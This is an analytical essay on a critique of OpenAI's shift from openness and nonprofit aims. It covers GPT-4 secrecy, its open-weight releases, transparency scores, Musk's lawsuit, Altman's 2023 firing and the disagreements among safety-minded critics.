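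OpenAI broke its word with GPT-4. It had promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but it kept GPT-4's details private mainly to stay ahead of its competitors. Its best defence is that the Charter required it to be at the cutting edge, so protecting its lead served the mission. Sharing the details with rivals might also have sped up the race that the Charter warned about. But OpenAI could justify almost any secret that way, and by 2023 its investors also stood to profit from its lead.

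Sutskever's "we were wrong" is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 claim that it had always planned to become less open. Both may be partly true. The founders expected to publish less as AI became dangerous, but OpenAI became less open before that point, for a reason they had not given.

### Would publishing the code have explained the failures?

In Xiang's view, shared code would help to explain the chatbots' failures. GPT-2 can be used to test this for one failure, OpenAI's inability to recognise its own chatbot's text. OpenAI had complete access to GPT-2, but its detector caught only about 95 percent of the text from the largest version. OpenAI considered the detector too unreliable to use alone and expected detection to get harder as models grew.

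The odd words that broke ChatGPT are a better example for Xiang. Researchers traced some of them to a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. The usual explanation is that these users' names appeared often enough in the text OpenAI used to build the model's vocabulary to get their own entries, but so rarely in the training text that the model never learned how to handle them. Outsiders could work this out because the vocabulary and the weights of GPT-2 were public, while the program code would have helped them very little.

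Xiang was right that secrecy made the failures harder to study, but she was wrong to ask for "code". Researchers would need the training data to study bias. Schmidt and his colleagues had mapped public recreations of the text behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 and easily found "awful stuff" in them, but they could not do the same for GPT-4. Schmidt argued that nobody can make an informed decision about where not to use the model without knowing what biases the data contains.

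### What OpenAI publishes now

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them. Earlier that year Altman had hinted at open models in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, which also raised the question of whether moving away from openness had been unnecessary and even bad for business. In October 2025 OpenAI added gpt-oss-safeguard, two models for classifying harmful content. Sutskever's prediction had not come true even at OpenAI, which he had left in 2024.

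These models are open-weight but not fully open-source, because OpenAI did not publish the training data or enough about it for others to rebuild them. They were also less capable than the models OpenAI was selling. Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger open-weight model further on biology and hacking to see how dangerous someone else could make it, and concluded that it would stay below the company's threshold for high risk. Middlebury ran the same kind of test on GPT-2, which suggests OpenAI could have kept releasing some models this way after 2019.

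OpenAI remains secretive about its leading models. Its score in the December 2025 transparency index fell by 14 points to 35 out of 100. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored the company on o3, which it sells but does not release. OpenAI got no points for information about the model itself, including its size and design.

Part of the fall in OpenAI's score came from the index itself, because the researchers had changed the questions and made several of them stricter. The average score also dropped, from 58 to 41. OpenAI's rank is more informative than its score. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, it was second in 2023 and fifth in 2025, ahead of only Meta. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic, which also keeps its weights private, disclosed more than OpenAI did. OpenAI disclosed only two things that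 Anthropic didn't, which were its policy on keeping and deleting user data and its rewards for people who report flaws.

Kambhampati's expectation that others would follow OpenAI has largely come true. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI no points for information about their models. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights but scored only 32 and 26.

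OpenAI has done better on the Charter's other expectation, that sharing safety research would become more important. In *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's blog about alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), the company's researchers promised to share early work that they would not otherwise have published. They compared the blog to a lab notebook and asked for feedback. But outsiders need access to the models to check much of this work, and OpenAI still decides who gets that access.

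## How does the article fit into the wider criticism of OpenAI?

### Karen Hao's reporting

Karen Hao, Xiang's source for life inside OpenAI, describes herself as the first journalist to profile the company. She spent three days at its office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators and outside experts. Many insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to speak or feared retaliation.

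Xiang dated Hao's visit to OpenAI to 2020, but that is when Hao's profile came out. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) covered the profile the same week, in February. According to Hao's later book, she arrived at the office in August 2019, only weeks after Microsoft's first investment and before GPT-3 or any paid product. Her findings were therefore older than Xiang's readers would have supposed. They are weak evidence of what the company was like when it released ChatGPT, but they do support Xiang's view that the change began well before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous.

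Hao found a company "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image", and keeping its employees loyal. Xiang repeats her profile's report that staff were now instructed to keep quiet about their work. Xiang also takes from the profile a remark by Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI. He suggested at a meeting about GPT-2 that its release be presented as a "success-story" in which OpenAI had done something ambitious and others were now replicating it.

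Some readers in 2020 thought the profile's tone was harsher than its evidence justified. Subbarao Kambhampati, who later criticised GPT-4's secrecy in an interview with Xiang, thought the profile read like a hit piece without an actual hit. This is partly fair, since evidence that a company is secretive and competitive doesn't show that it has betrayed its purpose. The same criticism applies to Xiang's article.

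Karen Hao made a similar criticism in *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025. Her Atlantic article adapted from the book draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes her conclusion that OpenAI "has become everything that it said it would not be", which is close to Xiang's headline, though nothing shows that Hao took it from there. Hao went further than Xiang by blaming OpenAI for making secrecy normal across the industry and doubting that the altruistic OpenAI had ever existed. If she is right to doubt this, returning to the promises of 2015 would not solve much. Her larger objection is that a very small group in Silicon Valley decides how AI develops.

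Hao now opposes the industry as well as reporting on it. She sits on the board of the AI Now Institute, which published Lévesque's report, and helped create a project that publicises grassroots resistance to AI. She told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to the book. Just before it came out, Altman recommended two other books about him that he had participated in.

### Elon Musk's complaint and lawsuit

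Less than two weeks before Xiang's article, Musk tweeted that OpenAI had become "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", according to Fortune (2023). He said he had meant OpenAI to be an open-source nonprofit. The tweet contains all three complaints in Xiang's title. Xiang added an account of the documents behind the accusation.

Xiang did not mention Musk's interests. He ran Tesla, which competed with OpenAI for researchers, and later in 2023 he founded xAI, a direct rival. His emails, published later, show him agreeing that OpenAI did not need to share its science.

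Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He argued that they had broken a commitment to keep the laboratory a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. He wanted $150 billion in damages, to be paid to a charitable trust, and a court order unwinding the for-profit structure. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself. It said he had created one in 2017 as OpenAI's proposed new structure, and had walked away when he did not get majority equity and full control. *OpenAI Is Today Unrecognizable* (2023), a post on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes this statement in a later update. The statement damages Musk's credibility, but it doesn't settle the legal question of whether Altman's and Brockman's messages to Musk had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use OpenAI's assets for a stated charitable purpose. If the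 messages had created one, Musk's own wish for a for-profit would not by itself have released Altman and Brockman from that duty.

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as untimely, including the one against Microsoft.

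Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date the deadline passed is a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer.

The verdict therefore doesn't rebut Xiang's critique. If anything, the finding that Musk waited too long to sue is consistent with the article's account, in which the important changes happened in 2019 and 2020 and OpenAI announced them publicly. The case helped OpenAI's critics more through its evidence than through its result. It made public the founders' emails, Altman's stakes in suppliers and Kolter's testimony about delayed models, though some of that evidence helped OpenAI.

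Musk's company xAI also lost a separate lawsuit accusing OpenAI of taking its trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 and did not let xAI amend its complaint again. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former employees.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

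OpenAI's main reply to the charge that it had become an ordinary company was that its nonprofit board controlled the business. The board tested this claim in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman.

One of the directors was Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that less than two months earlier, a journalist had asked her on stage whether she would really use the board's power to halt work on AGI, and she had avoided the question.

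Hao's account suggests that the directors acted because they had stopped trusting Altman. They had found that he "had not been forthcoming with them" on several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviews releases. Sutskever, also a director, told three others that he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". Hao reports that he worried Altman was slowing down research and making sound decisions about safety less likely. The worry about slower research does not fit a simple story of safety against profit.

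Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and learned of the decision only moments before it happened. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "very stunned". This counts against Musk's claim that Microsoft effectively controlled OpenAI, since a company in control would probably have known earlier.

But the board reversed Altman's firing within days. It had not explained its decision clearly, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees, even Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Some employees also feared losing a chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars, Hao reported. By spring 2025, all but one of the directors who had voted against Altman had left OpenAI, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

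Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that venture capitalists and Microsoft were in charge, regardless of the corporate structure. It pointed out that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's promised $10 billion, mostly as cloud computing credits. That gave Microsoft considerable leverage, because OpenAI could not train or run its models without computers.

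In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put more of the blame on the directors. After reading a detailed newspaper account in 2025, he argued that the directors either had a duty to fire Altman or were lying about what had happened. He still thought they had botched the firing, above all by failing to explain their reasons in time.

Both explanations are probably partly right, so the crisis is an imperfect test. If the board had published its evidence on the first day, it might have kept more of the staff on its side. Still, the episode supports Xiang's "for-profit" charge better than most of her article does. The nonprofit had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but the people it needed to run the company could leave, and the 2019 structure had given many of them a large financial reason to want the business to continue as before. OpenAI's investors could benefit from this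 without a vote on the board.

### Critics concerned with safety

Many of OpenAI's most effective critics since the article are former employees or board members. They tend to take AGI seriously and complain that OpenAI is not careful enough in building it.

In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly misled the board and that its members had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Fortune (2024) noted that her account came soon after damaging accusations from Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who had resigned and written that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". If Toner is right about ChatGPT, the nonprofit's board had no chance to discuss the product that turned OpenAI into a large business.

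In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks without retaliation. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compared them to Frances Haugen, who exposed internal research at Meta, and to Gebru at Google. It described a pattern in which idealistic employees run into obstacles and speak out, and the company then dissolves their team and says the team's work is everyone's responsibility.

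Like Xiang, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo criticized the company's secrecy, but he wanted it to be franker about danger, which publishing a model's code would not have achieved. In Fortune (2024), he described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. He also suspected that colleagues had left because they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unready for it, though he could not speak for all of them.

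Steven Adler, another former safety researcher, called the race to AGI a very risky gamble in January 2025. That week the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors with a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward, according to Fortune (2025). DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so anyone could download it. The model's quality and price put more pressure on OpenAI than its open availability did, but the episode shows why people who fear a race might not welcome a powerful open model.

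### Where the critics disagree

Xiang's article shares concerns with both sides of an old argument about the dangers of AI. It quotes Gebru and Bender, who want companies to deal with the harm AI does now and regard talk of AGI as a distraction. Xiang shares some of their doubts, writing that human-level AI "is not close to existing" and that many people doubt it ever will. But she also asks what would happen if OpenAI succeeded in building it, the question that worries Kokotajlo and Adler.

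These groups hold very different views. Sutskever, who helped to remove Altman, told new researchers in 2023 that OpenAI would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI, because governments would want the technology and OpenAI's scientists would need protection. One researcher who was there told Hao that some colleagues believed AGI would bring a rapture. Bender would presumably see this as proof that OpenAI's leaders imagine themselves as gods. A safety-minded critic might find the bunker absurd but still think Sutskever was right to worry about who controlled the company.

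The two groups also want different things from openness. In March 2023, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors answered an open letter, signed by Musk among others, that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In their reply, they asked for regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, which a company can do without giving the model away.

Many safety-minded critics think publishing the weights of a powerful model is itself dangerous, a view close to Sutskever's 2016 argument that open release could help someone unscrupulous. A nonprofit board can also order the company to withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Anyone who wants the board to be able to stop a model's use therefore has some reason to prefer closed models. However, closed models make it harder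 for outsiders to check whether the board ever uses that power.

OpenAI's critics disagree about its decision to withhold GPT-2. Xiang allowed that the decision partly reflected a concern for safety, but criticised it as "not very 'open'". Brundage, whose remark about the decision Xiang had used as evidence of spin, defended the caution after he left OpenAI. In March 2025 the company published an account of its approach to safety that treated the slow release as too cautious in hindsight. Brundage liked most of the document but accused OpenAI of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way", according to Fortune (2025). He argued that releasing the model in steps had been sensible given what people knew at the time.

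Xiang asked whether OpenAI would see that AGI was "shared responsibly, developed openly, and without a profit motive", which treats openness and profit as parts of the same problem. In 2025 OpenAI became more open by releasing open-weight models in August, but more commercial by removing the caps on investors' profits in October. Its concessions to the attorneys general that autumn gave the nonprofit more power over safety, but they would not satisfy a critic who mainly objects that OpenAI keeps its best models closed.

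OpenAI's critics agree more about releasing information than about releasing weights. Gebru and Bender want to know what went into a model, and Kokotajlo wants staff to be free to publish what they know about its risks. In IBM's *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, Hao similarly complained that outsiders no longer have any "visibility into their datasets". OpenAI could meet many of these demands without releasing the weights of another model.

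### How readers received the article

Slashdot, a forum for technology news, posted an extract from Xiang's article on the day it came out, and the post drew 115 comments. In many of them, readers argued about whether AI deserves to be called intelligent. Several readers were unsurprised that a project backed by Musk and Thiel had turned to making a profit, and one reminded the others that Musk had hired away OpenAI's developers for Tesla before he left.

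Another reader questioned Xiang's claim that OpenAI's technology was likely to automate some work at employees' expense. Xiang had mentioned that Google was praising AI that completes code while laying off thousands of people, and the reader could not see how such a tool could have caused the layoffs. Xiang only mentioned the two facts together and gave no evidence that one led to the other.

Tsai found the article through the forum Hacker News and quoted it on his blog without comment. The link blog Kottke recommended it and said people should stop believing "hardcore capitalists" who make promises like OpenAI's. After GPT-4 came out, the blog Pixel Envy returned to the article in *OpenAI Is Everything It Promised Not to Be*. The post suggested that OpenAI should have foreseen competition and safety concerns, and asked why it chose a name that was "objectively incorrect".
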